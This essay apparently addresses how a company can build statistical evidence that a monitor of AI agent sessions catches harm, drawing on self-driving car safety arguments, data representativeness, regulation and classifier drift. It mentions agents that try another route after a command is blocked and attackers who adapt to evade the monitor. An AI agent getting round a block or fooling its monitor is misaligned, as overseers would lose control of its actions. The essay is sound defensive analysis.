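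Suppose that silent running lasts three months, the monitor catches all 300 harmful sessions, and the audits are good enough to establish this. The company's assessor began with 72% confidence in a miss rate of at most 0.01%. For 95% confidence in no misses, the table gives k = 0.5, which allows another 150 harmful sessions. A monitor that only just meets the 0.01% goal may still miss one of them, and allowing for this shortens the horizon to about 110 sessions, or a little over a month. An owner who can tolerate an occasional miss would do better to claim a bound on the miss rate, since even a monitor that misses only 1% of harmful sessions has a 37% chance of a month without a miss.

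Silent running can't show how staff will treat the alarms or how agents will react to being stopped. It also protects nobody, so the company has to keep its existing safeguards.

When alarms are advisory, staff see each one and decide whether to stop the session. The company can now measure how quickly staff respond and how often they dismiss a correct alarm. Since at least nine in ten alarms will be false, staff may get used to dismissing them.

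Reviewers may also stop looking for harm that the monitor hasn't flagged. *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Osyk, 2019) describes a related problem in test cars, where human supervisors find it harder to keep the car safe as the software fails less often. The safety argument for a test programme therefore has to consider how well supervisors perform at the failure rate they will face. For the same reason, the company shouldn't assume that reviewers who caught most of the harm during silent running will still do so once they have alarms to rely on. Some of them should keep auditing random sessions without seeing the monitor's verdicts.

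In the third stage, the monitor stops sessions itself, and the company first learns how much harm a false alarm does when no person filters it out. An agent stopped halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable, and an agent whose command is blocked may try to reach the same result another way. The company also loses some information, because it no longer sees what a stopped session would have led to. It can limit the damage from false alarms by starting with stops that are easy to reverse, such as pausing a session until someone looks at it.

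Bishop and colleagues assume in their model that neither the system nor its use changes between the past record and the future period. Giving the monitor authority to block commands changes its use. Its verdict on an agent's first suspicious command should carry over from silent running, because the session is the same up to that point. But the silent record contains no cases of what an agent does after a block.

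### When to go back a stage

Regulators of self-driving cars already use stages. California set rules for testing with a safety driver in 2014 and for driverless testing and deployment in 2018. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* proposes a staged permit scheme with provisional status and a return to an earlier stage.

How a company should step back depends on how the monitor failed. If the monitor wrongly stops too many sessions, or its stops cause damage, the company should take away its authority to stop sessions and return to advisory alarms. If the monitor misses harm, the company should restore whatever safeguards it relaxed because it trusted the monitor, such as human approval of risky commands or a sealed environment. Taking away the monitor's authority in that case would leave the agents even less supervised.

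Giving the monitor more authority and giving the agents more freedom are separate decisions. A company could let the monitor stop sessions while keeping every other safeguard. Most of the danger from misses comes later, when the company lets agents do more because the monitor is watching them.

Some problems should trigger a step back before any customer suffers harm:

- An audit finds more misses than the limit for the current stage.
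- Staff dismiss correct alarms or can't keep up with the queue.
- The audits shrink until they could no longer detect an unacceptable miss rate.
- The agents begin a kind of work that the record doesn't cover.

The company should set these limits before each stage begins. If it waits until after the first miss, it will be tempted to find a reason why that miss doesn't count.

### Koopman's objection

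Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues against bootstrapping, which uses early mishap-free driving to justify further driving. In *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), the summary of a talk, he says the practice exposes road users to undue risk. He makes the same criticism of "probably perfect" arguments, which start from confidence that a system has no faults, and of phased deployment as a way to show that an update is safe. In his slides, *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), he concludes that "safety testing" without a driver in the car is unsafe and that bootstrapping won't fix this.

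The nine-car pilot illustrates his point. If the car belongs to the bad 20%, other people on the road are at risk until the developer finds out. A low probability of a mishap may satisfy the developer, but pedestrians never agreed to take part in the test. Koopman adds in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that overall failure rates don't show, among other things, whether a new system shifts risk from one group to another. Similarly, a monitor could have a low overall miss rate even if nearly all its misses affected one customer.

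Koopman (2023), in *Autonomous Vehicle Policy Issues*, considers early records far too short to prove safety, which he estimates takes more than 100 million miles. Each company had driven about 5 million in San Francisco. He contrasts the software defects that came to light after deployment with the belief that a robotaxi with lidar, cameras and radar would never run into the back of a bus. An assessor who shared that belief would have set the prior confidence too high, making every horizon calculated from it too long.

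Rare hazards make the problem worse. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, imagine a developer with 100 million miles of recorded road data, ten billion simulated miles based on that data, and ten million miles of road tests. A hazard that occurs once in 100 million miles has a 37% chance of being absent from the road data. If there are 50 such hazards, about 18 will be missing, and the fleet will meet one of those 18 every five or six million miles.

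*No, you don't need to drive a billion miles*, a commentary on the mileage calculations, argues that the aim is to decide that a car is unlikely to be much worse than human drivers, which takes less evidence than proving it better. Teenagers get a licence after a basic test because people presume they will drive about as well as other teenagers. Koopman and Wagner point out that this presumption relies on long experience of how people's abilities develop. No comparable experience exists for driving software, so passing a test is weaker evidence of how it will handle situations outside the test.

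### Extending the safety case instead

Koopman would base bootstrapping on the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. He and Wagner accept that developers will have to deploy with some uncertainty, but before even a small pilot they want good evidence, from rigorous engineering and as much testing as is practicable, that the system will be acceptably safe. They reject the excuse that later updates will fix the bugs.

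After deployment, the developer tracks safety performance indicators, measurements tied to specific claims in the safety case. A near miss can show that a claim is false before anyone gets hurt. Koopman and Wagner argue that if near misses are much more common than accidents, finding and fixing their causes can build confidence faster than accidents occur.

The company's safety case might claim that the monitor checks every command before it runs. Staff can test this by counting the commands that ran before the check finished. Ten such commands in a month would disprove the claim, even if all ten were harmless and the monitor had caught every harmful command. Staff would miss this problem if they counted only mishaps.

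Bishop and colleagues see their method as compatible with this approach, and they thank Koopman for comments on earlier versions of their paper. They offer the mathematics as a formal way to represent a safety argument that grows with the evidence, and they limit its use:

- The decision maker must have justified confidence in the system before even small-scale operation begins.
- The system and its use must stay the same, unless someone can show convincingly that a change doesn't make it less safe.
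- Predictions for a whole service life suit simple vehicles in controlled places, such as mines and factories. For cars on public roads, the method covers only the early period.
- A single mishap ends the argument. If the target is less than one serious accident in 100 million kilometres, they consider total loss of confidence a reasonable response to one in the first 100,000.

These conditions rule out careless bootstrapping, in which a developer starts with little evidence and gathers the rest by exposing the public to the system. They don't settle who may impose the remaining risk on whom. That question arises later for an agent monitor than for a car, because the monitor can first run silently, which adds no danger of its own.

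Prior confidence is the hardest condition for a learned monitor to meet. Bishop and colleagues think it plausible that a very simple monitor, such as one that brakes when a laser scanner detects a fixed obstacle, has no faults. Strigini (2021) notes that perfection becomes less likely as the environment gets more complex, partly because designers have to accept some misses to keep false alarms down. The company made that trade-off when it chose a threshold that flags 1,000 sessions a month rather than 100,000. Without a claim that the monitor is perfect, the company's assessor has to accept shorter horizons.

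The past cases must also come from the same mix as the future ones. Bishop and colleagues warn that this is hardest to ensure while operation is small, since one test vehicle can't sample every region where the fleet will eventually drive. Similarly, three months of silent running on one customer's sessions wouldn't sample the sessions of the company's other customers.

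## Representative data over a long service life

A record is representative when it contains the kinds of cases the monitor will meet, in roughly the proportions of its operational profile. If the monitor will stay in service for 20 years, that profile covers all 20, but the owner has to estimate the profile from the first one or two years.

### True proportions and enough of each kind

Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, define a classifier's failure probability by adding up, over every input it gets wrong, the chance of meeting that input. The miss rate works the same way if the owner sorts harmful cases into kinds:

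miss rate = w₁ × m₁ + w₂ × m₂ + …

Here w is a kind's share of all harmful cases, and m is the monitor's miss rate on that kind. An owner who estimates the overall miss rate by simply counting misses needs cases in their true proportions. Finding out where the monitor fails requires enough cases of every important kind, including the rare ones.

One set of data seldom does both. Suppose that of the company's 100 harmful sessions a month, 94 involve deleted files, five involve stolen passwords and one involves sabotaged backups. After three months without a miss, the record looks like this:

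| Kind of harm | Harmful cases | Upper bound on miss rate, 95% confidence | Months needed for a 1% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted files | 282 | 1.1% | 3.2 |
| Stolen passwords | 15 | 18% | 60 |
| Sabotaged backups | 3 | 63% | 299 |
| All kinds | 300 | 1% | 3 |

The company can claim an overall miss rate below 1% even though its monitor may be missing more than half of all backup sabotage, because such sabotage is so rare that it hardly affects the total. But if one destroyed backup does more damage than 100 deleted files, the company shouldn't rely on the overall rate.

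The company could instead write 100 test sessions of each kind. Suppose the monitor misses one file deletion, two password thefts and 30 acts of sabotage. The test exposes the weakness on sabotage, but dividing the 33 misses by 300 gives a miss rate of 11%, about eight times too high. Reweighting corrects this by multiplying each kind's miss rate by its real share:

0.94 × 1% + 0.05 × 2% + 0.01 × 30% = 1.3%

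The correction makes the estimate somewhat less precise. Only 100 of the 300 test sessions are the kind that makes up 94% of real harm, so the balanced set estimates the overall rate about as precisely as 150 sessions drawn in their true proportions would.

The real shares are also uncertain. Three cases of sabotage in 300 are consistent with a true share anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%, so the reweighted miss rate could be anywhere from 1.1% to 1.9%. The company should estimate the shares from audits, because estimates based on the monitor's own flags will be too low for the kinds of cases it tends to miss.

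Developers of driving software often collect data to cover a wide range of conditions. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes route planning that covers as many required conditions as possible in the fewest kilometres. It also describes how Waymo uses an automated critic to pick out poor driving from more than 100 million autonomous miles and feeds those cases into a simulator. Data selected in these ways is good for finding weaknesses, but developers can't use it to estimate how common those weaknesses are unless they have recorded each case's chance of selection.

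### What one year of history leaves out

Suppose a condition occurs at random, on average once every T years. The probability that t years pass without it is e^(−t/T). A condition that occurs on average once every five years therefore has an 82% chance (e^(−1/5)) of being absent from a one-year record, but a 98% chance (1 − e^(−20/5)) of occurring at least once during a 20-year service life.

| Condition occurs on average | Absent from one year of history | Appears in a 20-year life |
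|---|---|---|
| once a year | 37% | almost 100% |
| once in 5 years | 82% | 98% |
| once in 20 years | 95% | 63% |
| once in 100 years | 99% | 18% |

The conditions in the middle rows are the most troublesome, because they are rare enough to be missing from the record but will probably occur while the monitor is in service.

A larger fleet helps collect data on some rare conditions. Flooded underpasses are local, so 1,000 cars in different cities may encounter many in one year. A volcanic ash cloud or satellite navigation failure affects every car in a region at once, so adding cars produces more cases of the same event, but no more events. A million cars can gather the hours for a proven-in-use argument in about three years, but their data will cover only three winters.

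Agent monitors have the same problem. When researchers publish a flaw in widely used software, thousands of agents may start doing unfamiliar repair work in the same week. The company runs a million sessions a month, but that volume doesn't make such weeks happen more often.

Seasonal conditions are at least predictable. A record from March to May omits year-end accounting and the Christmas shopping rush, when customers give their agents different work. Three months provided enough cases for the 1% claim, but for a claim about the whole year, the company needs at least 12 months of records or some other evidence about the missing nine.

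Even a full year of data can overrepresent later months if use is growing. If sessions double every six months, a record that starts in January has 39% of its cases from October to December and only 14% from January to March. Reweighting by quarter fixes this, as long as each quarter contains enough harmful cases.

One winter can also differ from the next. Suppose a vehicle monitor has gone three winters without a weather-related miss. If each winter counts as a single case, the formula for a clean record implies that up to 63% of winters could contain conditions that would cause a miss. After ten clean winters, the limit is still 26%. Counting each winter as one case is the most cautious approach, since every winter contains many separate storms, but evidence about the differences between winters accumulates at only one winter a year.

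### Kinds of harm that nobody has seen yet

An owner can estimate how much is missing without knowing what it is. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a method that he credited to Alan Turing:

chance that the next case is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / number of cases

The estimate works because each case in the record can be treated as if it were the next to arrive. It would have been new only if no other case in the record was of its kind. The share of such cases therefore estimates how often the next case will be of a new kind.

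Suppose the company's 300 harmful sessions include 12 kinds that appeared once each. The chance that the next harmful session is of a new kind is about 12/300, or 4%. This estimate is rough, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 7% if another six kinds appeared twice each.

This can invalidate a claim of a 1% miss rate. If the company tested each known kind and reweighted the results, it gave unseen kinds a weight of zero. Missing just a quarter of the new kinds would bring the monitor's miss rate to 1%, even if it missed none of the familiar ones.

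A claim based on 300 clean live cases is stronger, because those 12 kinds were new to the monitor when they appeared, and it caught each one. But after only 12 catches, the miss rate on such cases could still be 22%. Since they make up 4% of all cases, that would add 0.9 percentage points to the overall miss rate, nearly the whole allowance. If the company trains the next version on those 12 sessions, it can no longer use them to test how that version handles unfamiliar harm.

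The answer depends on how the company defines a kind. The next session is certain to be new if every session is its own kind, and no further harm will count as new if all harm is one kind. A sensible definition separates cases that the monitor might treat differently, and staff should settle it before they look at the results.

Clusters can hide the problem completely. If ten faults each caused 30 similar sessions, no kind appears exactly once among the 300 cases, so the formula gives zero. Counting faults instead of sessions gives ten cases of ten different kinds, and an estimate of 100%. The second estimate is crude but much closer to the truth, because every fault so far has been new.

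The estimate also leaves out any kind of harm that both the monitor and the audits have missed every time, and it applies only to the next case. Good and George Toulmin extended the method in 1956 to predict how many new kinds will appear over a longer period. Their formula becomes unstable once that period is longer than the record, so one year of history can't give a dependable count of the new kinds that will appear in the next 19.

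### What the rules require

None of the main rules and guidance on AI data specifies how many cases or how long a record a developer needs before deployment. They differ on whether the developer must keep the data representative afterwards.

In the European Commission's text, *Article 10* of the European Union's AI Act requires the data for training, validating and testing a high-risk system to be "relevant, sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also suit the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system. The provider must assess how much data is needed, but the article gives no figure. A combination of data sets can meet the standard, so an owner can use one set that keeps cases in their true proportions and another that has enough cases of each kind.

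Article 10 covers the data used in development, while the European Commission's text of *Article 72* requires the provider to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime. The provider must use this data to evaluate whether the system still complies with the act's requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements include Article 10, so Article 72 comes close to requiring providers to keep the data representative, though it does not mention representativeness. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, including a template, by 2 September 2027.

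Neither duty has much effect yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Article 10 until 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for those covered by the act's list of product laws. Article 72 still applies from 2 August 2026, the act's general starting date, but there are no requirements in force to check compliance against until December 2027.

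A provider that put the first unit of a model on the market before the relevant date can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Providers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A privately used monitor could remain outside Article 10 for a 20-year service life if its design didn't change significantly, so its owner would have a reason not to improve it.

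The act may not apply directly to either monitor described so far. Cars fall under separate EU vehicle legislation, and the act would cover the company's agent monitor only if its use made it high-risk, for example as a safety component of critical infrastructure.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers AI in production cars. Abbaspour and colleagues list representativeness, completeness and independence between data sets among the properties it sets out for data. The standard also describes a data life cycle, which is meant to identify gaps in the data that could affect safety and propose countermeasures, according to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026). In the last stage, maintenance, developers keep monitoring and updating the data while the cars are on the road. ISO's draft of August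 2024 has sections on collecting field data, on re-approval after retraining and on "continual, periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument".

ISO/PAS 8800 leaves the amount of data to the developer. It assumes the developer has already worked out an acceptable error rate for the AI component under two older standards, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) disputes this assumption for Level 3 cars, which drive themselves but can ask a human to take over. Without that error rate, a developer can't calculate how many cases would be enough.

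ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system isn't good enough, such as when a camera works properly but the model fails to recognise a pedestrian. Salako and Muhammad note that the standard explicitly calls for safety activities during operation as well as before it. The developer decides what risk is acceptable and uses that to set a validation target, such as a distance to drive.

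In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency calls data representative if its key characteristics are distributed as they will be in real use, and complete if it covers the whole range of permitted conditions. Applicants set their own data requirements, and the agency expects them to record data in service for a continuing safety assessment.

The US Food and Drug Administration's 2024 guidance on planned changes to AI medical devices lets a manufacturer get approval in advance for a set of future changes if it describes how it will test each one and on what data. The test data should represent the patients who will use the device, so in effect the manufacturer shows again with every change that its data are representative.

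| Rule or guidance | Amount of data | Period | When data must be representative |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 10 | provider assesses it | none | during development |
| AI Act, Article 72 | none | the system's lifetime | indirectly, throughout service |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | developer sets it | none | maintained in service |
| ISO 21448 | developer derives it from acceptable risk | none | at validation, with field monitoring afterwards |
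| European aviation guidance | applicant sets it | none | at approval, with monitoring in service |
| US medical device guidance | manufacturer sets it in the plan | none | at approval and at each planned change |

Article 72 requires the provider to keep collecting data throughout the system's lifetime, but it does not require a record of that length before the system is sold.

Bensalem and colleagues complained in 2023 that standards and guidelines offered only high-level principles and left the methods open to interpretation. Newer texts describe the process in more detail but are no more specific about how much data is enough. This is defensible, because a single number would make little sense for both a parking aid and a robotaxi, but it leaves the developer to choose the number and an assessor to decide whether to accept it.

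Research offers limited help with keeping data representative. *From Data Quality to Data Trustworthiness in AI-Driven Software-Intensive Embedded Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch and Olsson, 2026) reviewed 27 studies of data quality in vehicles, industrial equipment and similar systems. Only five dealt with representativeness, which the review places at the collection and training stages. Ten dealt with unfamiliar inputs during operation and nine with drift, but no study followed data through a system's whole life.

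### Keeping to the conditions in the record

If the operating record contains no rain, the owner can forbid driving in the rain. Engineers call the set of conditions in which a car is permitted to drive its operational design domain. Restricting this domain is the quickest remedy because it matches the operational profile to the existing evidence, without waiting for more data.

Restricting when the car drives helps only as far as the restriction works. Suppose 10% of harmful cases would occur in rain, and a rain detector keeps the car off the road in 95% of them. Rain then accounts for about 0.55% of the remaining harmful cases. If the monitor missed all of those, they would make up more than half of a 1% allowance for missed cases. Rain can also start mid-journey, and the car then has to keep driving at least until it finds somewhere safe to stop.

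A list of permitted conditions is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because nobody can forbid a condition they haven't thought of. The company could limit its agents to the tools and kinds of task that appear in the monitor's record. A simple program can enforce the list of tools, but it can't restrict what an agent does with a permitted tool, so new kinds of harm can still arise.

Restrictions also slow learning. A car barred from driving in rain builds up no record in those conditions, so an owner who later wants to lift the ban has to start with tests and a small pilot.

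### Simulating rare conditions

Simulation can supply cases that would take decades to collect. Abbaspour and colleagues mention Adver-City, a data set that recreates dangerous road layouts from real accident reports and adds heavy fog and glare. For an agent monitor, staff can write simulated sessions set during a year-end closing or a security emergency.

For a rare condition, simulation can provide m in the miss-rate formula, but w, the condition's share, has to come from other sources, such as weather records or accident statistics. As with planted sessions, a miss rate measured in simulated fog may not hold in real fog.

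Someone also has to think of the condition first, and Abbaspour and colleagues recommend structured methods for doing so. In a hazard and operability study, for example, analysts apply words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to each part of the data and might notice that it contains no pedestrians at night. Abbaspour and colleagues warn that the method is laborious and relies on expert judgement. Using it should reduce the 4% share of harmful cases that are of unknown kinds, but the owner will learn by how much only when new kinds stop appearing in live use.

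### Renewing the evidence on a schedule

The owner can also recalculate the claim at fixed intervals from recent cases. A rolling 12-month window always contains about 1,200 harmful cases and covers every season. If the monitor missed none of them, these cases support a claim that the miss rate is below 0.25%.

But a window that discards old cases also discards rare ones. A condition that occurs once in five years will be missing from most 12-month windows, even if the monitor encountered it two years ago. The company should keep every important harmful session it has ever found and run the current monitor on all of them at each renewal. It can then use recent operation to estimate how often each kind of case occurs, and the archive to test the monitor on enough of the rare kinds.

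The archive is useful as a test only while it stays out of the training data. Abbaspour and colleagues describe how developers often break this rule by accident, by splitting successive frames of one video between the training and test sets. The company would make the same mistake if it trained on 29 sessions caused by a faulty tool and tested on the thirtieth.

How often the company should update its tests depends on how quickly new kinds of harmful session appear. At 100 harmful sessions a month and a 4% chance that each is of a new kind, the company should expect about one new kind a week at first. If it updates its tests only once a year, they could be missing dozens of kinds by the time of the next update.

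## How drift makes old evidence expire

A rolling 12-month record gives a case from eleven months ago the same weight as one from yesterday. That is reasonable only if the monitor would do as well on today's harmful cases as it did on last year's. Drift is a change over time in the cases the monitor receives or in what counts as the right answer, and it can raise the miss rate even when the monitor's software stays the same. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists changes in calibration, communication, human behaviour and task scope among the reasons a well-supported claim can lapse during operation.

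### Three kinds of drift

A monitor's miss rate can change because the mix of harmful cases changes. In an earlier example, the company's monitor missed 1% of file deletions, 2% of password thefts and 30% of backup sabotage. Its overall miss rate was only 1.3%, because sabotage made up 1% of the harm. If sabotage grows to 10% of the harm and file deletions shrink by the same amount, the miss rate rises to about 4%, although the monitor is no worse at catching any of the three. If password thefts grow from 5% to 10% instead, the miss rate barely moves. The same kind of drift affects a vehicle monitor when electric scooters become common on streets that used to have mostly cars, and the extreme case is conditions that nobody has seen before.

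Harmful cases can also become more or less common. Suppose the company's harmful sessions double to 200 a month, in the same proportions as before. The monitor will miss twice as many of them, but its miss rate will stay the same.

The failure probability per case can change a lot under this kind of drift. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) simulates a classifier that is ideal for data in which 25% of cases belong to one class. The set-up implies that the classifier misses 33% of that class and wrongly flags 6% of the other. When the class grows to 75% of the data, the overall error rate doubles from 13% to 26%, though the classifier still misses 33% of that class. An owner who watched only the overall error rate would think the classifier had got worse.

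Finally, the definition of harmful behaviour can change even if the agents' behaviour doesn't. Suppose the company's agents routinely send customer documents to an outside translation service, and a new contract forbids it. The monitor still passes these sessions, but each one now counts as a miss. If there are 20 of them a month, a monitor that used to miss 10 of 100 harmful sessions a month now misses 30 of 120, or 25%.

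Moderators of online speech face this problem constantly because the meanings of words and the norms for using them change. *HALTT* (2026), which describes a dictionary of hateful terms covering over a century of usage, cites studies in which hate speech classifiers performed much worse on text from a different period than their training data. An operator can also change the rules deliberately. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) tests safety classifiers on a rule absent from their training, with an added component that estimates whether each verdict is correct and can reverse it. This brought the catch rate for the new rule to within 1.8 percentage points of the rate for the rules they were trained on in one data set, but a gap remained in another.

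Each kind of drift leaves some of the old evidence usable:

| What changes | Effect on the miss rate | What the old cases can still support |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of harmful cases | changes it, if the monitor catches some kinds better than others | an estimate reweighted to the new mix |
| How common harmful cases are | none | the miss rate, but not the expected number of misses |
| What counts as harmful | changes it, unless the monitor happens to do equally well under the new rule | an estimate after staff relabel the old cases |

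Reweighting and relabelling are possible only if the company kept full logs and the owner knows what has changed. Several things may have changed at once, as in Podkopaev and Ramdas's example of a disease that becomes more common in flu season while mutations alter its symptoms. An owner who can't tell which changes are under way can more simply stop relying on the oldest cases.

### How far back to look

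A miss rate estimated from a short record depends heavily on chance because the record contains few cases. A longer record reduces that error but includes cases from a time when the monitor's miss rate was different. The best length balances these two sources of error.

Suppose the company learns the right answer for L harmful cases a month. Today's miss rate is p, and it has been rising by d a month. The company averages the last w months, which contain L × w cases. The squared error due to chance is about p(1 − p)/(Lw). The average also describes the middle of the window, w/2 months ago, when the miss rate was lower by dw/2. Adding the square of that lag gives

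squared error = p(1 − p)/(Lw) + (dw/2)²

A longer window shrinks the first term and increases the second. The total is smallest where its derivative with respect to w is zero:

−p(1 − p)/(Lw²) + d²w/2 = 0

Solving for w gives the best window:

w = (2p(1 − p)/(Ld²))^(1/3)

If a monitor sees 100 harmful cases a month and its miss rate is 10% and rising by one percentage point a month, the best window of past data for estimating its current miss rate is about 2.6 months.

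| Months averaged | Typical error from chance (points) | Lag behind today's rate (points) | Combined error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| 2.6 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 5.0 | 5.1 |

Even with the best window, the company's estimate is typically off by about two percentage points, and it is more likely to be too low than too high. Averaging ten months gives a much steadier estimate, but it is around 5%, while the monitor now misses 10%.

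More data helps less when there is drift. With ten times as many harmful cases a month, the best window shrinks to about five weeks and the error roughly halves, whereas without drift the error would fall by more than two thirds. If audits establish the right answer for only ten harmful cases a month, the best window is 5.6 months and the typical error is nearly five points, half the miss rate.

Drift rules out the strictest claims. The company needed 30 months of harmful cases without a miss to support a miss rate below 0.1%. If the miss rate rises by one percentage point a month, a monitor that misses nothing today will exceed 0.1% in about three days. Even a rise of 0.04 points a year matters, because the average over a 30-month record lags 15 months behind the present. The current rate would then be 0.05 points above that average, which is half the 0.1% limit. Under the faster drift,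 operating history can't support the claim however long the company waits, because it would need about 3,000 current harmful cases within days. Only planted sessions could supply that many, and they may not resemble real harm.

The 299 clean cases behind the 1% claim also support it only as an average over the three months they took to collect. They are weaker evidence for the last day alone.

To use the formula, the owner must also know d, which a short record can't reveal. With 100 harmful cases a month and a miss rate near 10%, each monthly figure is typically off by three percentage points. The slope of a straight line fitted to six of these figures has a standard error of about 0.7 points a month, so a real rise of one point a month could easily be mistaken for chance. After 12 months the standard error falls to about 0.25 points a month and the rise is clear, but by then the miss rate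 has gone up by 12 points.

The owner could instead fit a line through ten months of results and use the line's latest value, which removes the lag. The typical error would be about 1.9 points, slightly smaller than with the best average, but only if the rise had been steady for all ten months.

### How fast deployed classifiers decay

A rise of one percentage point a month is fast, but researchers have measured drift more than half as fast. For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 19,650 harmless prompts and 3,900 jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a language model ignore its safety training. The prompts dated from February to December 2023. They trained a jailbreak detector on the first month and left it unchanged. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months, about 0.6 points a month. For a monitor with that drift and 100 harmful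 cases a month, the best window is about three months.

The data are partly simulated. Piet and colleagues had 76 jailbreak templates from a website where users voted on them, and drew ten prompts a day, assuming that people use whatever is popular or rising in popularity. They added about 900 jailbreaks posted on forums and prompt-sharing sites. The templates are real, but how accurately the simulation captures the speed at which one replaces another depends on how well votes reflect use.

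Malware detectors have a longer record. Some malware generates thousands of domain names a day to stay in contact with its operators, and defenders train classifiers to tell these names from legitimate ones. In *DRIFT*, Lee, Jung and Jeong (2026) trained such classifiers on names from 2017 to 2019 and tested them on names from each of the next six years. The labels are unusually reliable because the malicious names come from reverse-engineered malware.

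| Detector, trained on 2017–2019 | Misses, 2020 | Misses, 2025 | False alarms, 2020 | False alarms, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMT, an earlier design | 6.9% | 10.3% | 2.3% | 7.2% |
| DRIFT, built to resist drift | 4.0% | 6.7% | 3.3% | 9.7% |

HMT's miss rate rose by less than 0.06 points a month, a tenth of the monthly rise for jailbreaks. If a monitor drifts that slowly and receives 100 harmful cases a month, its owner could average results over about 18 months. No single window therefore suits all monitors, and an owner needs evidence about drift in the monitor's own field.

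The decay was also uneven. HMT's false alarm rate stayed between 2.1% and 2.8% from 2020 to 2023, then jumped to 6.6% in 2024. All but one of the compared detectors had a similar jump, which Lee and colleagues attribute to new ways of naming legitimate sites. An owner could not have predicted this jump from the previous four years' rates. DRIFT missed 5% of all malicious names in the test years, but 14% of those from malware families that were absent from its training data.

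Classifiers of human behaviour can fail faster. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) followed a classifier of questions on the Stack Exchange forums for 52 weeks. At the start, it ranked a random positive example above a random negative one about 76% of the time. By the end, it did so less than 45% of the time, which is worse than chance. The task is far from safety monitoring, but the result shows that a year can be enough to make a classifier useless.

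Overall accuracy can hide a rise in missed detections, the part of the decay that matters for safety. *Hatevolution* (2025) tested language models on hate speech from 2017 to 2022. Most got worse at recognising hateful posts over that period and better at recognising harmless ones. If harmless posts are far more common, a model used for moderation could make fewer errors overall while missing a larger share of hateful posts.

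Old test sets can hide decay too. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a safety classifier in production that was updated six times in response to new forms of jailbreak or kinds of harm it did not yet cover. It points out that the usual benchmarks for such classifiers stay largely fixed as new jailbreaks appear. A monitor could keep the same score on the company's archive of old harmful sessions for years while missing more and more of the new ones.

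### Opponents who adapt

Drift from ordinary causes may raise or lower the miss rate, but people trying to get past a monitor push it up, because they repeat what works and give up what gets caught. Lee and colleagues found that malicious and legitimate domain names grew more alike over nine years, and that many newer malicious names were pronounceable, apparently to pass as names chosen by people. Piet and colleagues assume that attackers don't know about the detector or don't tailor prompts to it, so its miss rate could rise faster against attackers who know about it and tailor their prompts to it.

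The average catch rate is unreliable against such opponents. The earlier monitor caught 95% of password thefts and 40% of slow sabotage. If opponents switch from theft to sabotage until it makes up nine in ten harmful sessions, the monitor's overall catch rate falls from about 90% to 46%. Since opponents can choose the mix, the owner should plan around the catch rate for the kind of harm the monitor misses most often. A long record of caught thefts helps little, because it mostly covers attacks that opponents will stop using.

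### Comparing inputs

The easiest way to look for drift is to compare this month's inputs with those from the period the record covers. The company could compare the length of sessions, the tools that agents use or the monitor's own scores. These comparisons don't require any right answers, so the company can use all 1,000,000 sessions.

With that many sessions, even trivial changes look statistically significant. If the share of sessions that use a database tool rises from 10% to 10.2%, the difference is almost five times its standard error, but it probably has no effect on the miss rate. Important changes can also be too small to detect. If all 100 harmful sessions in a month began to use that tool, its share would rise by 0.01 percentage points, a quarter of the standard error. The company could compare only confirmed harmful sessions, but the monitor flagged nearly all of those, so a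 kind of harm that it misses would not show up. Comparing inputs also can't detect a change in how sessions should be classified if the sessions themselves stay the same.

The visible size of a change also doesn't show how much harm it does. Podkopaev and Ramdas tested a classifier of handwritten digits on images that they blurred, shifted sideways or covered with a zigzag line. Shifting looks like the mildest change to a person, but it was the only one that consistently raised the error rate by more than the ten points they allowed. In a similar test on photographs with three levels of fog, only the thickest fog consistently did serious damage. In *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) make the same point about self-driving cars: unusual inputs are not always dangerous, and a good detector of them may still be a poor safety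 monitor.

Some owners watch the false alarm rate instead, because staff see every false alarm. But that rate can stay level while the monitor stops working. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) tested a monitor for attacks on an industrial test installation over several years of data. After the installation's configuration changed, recalibrating or retraining the monitor kept false alarms low, but the monitor detected only two of six attacks.

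### Testing the errors themselves

Podkopaev and Ramdas propose testing for a rise in the error rate, which is what the owner cares about. The owner sets a tolerance, such as five percentage points, and uses a labelled sample from before deployment to calculate an upper bound on the original error rate. As right answers arrive during operation, the owner updates a lower bound on the current rate. The test raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance. The lower bound comes from a confidence sequence, so the owner can check it after every case. The test allows for right answers that arrive late, but they delay the alarm.

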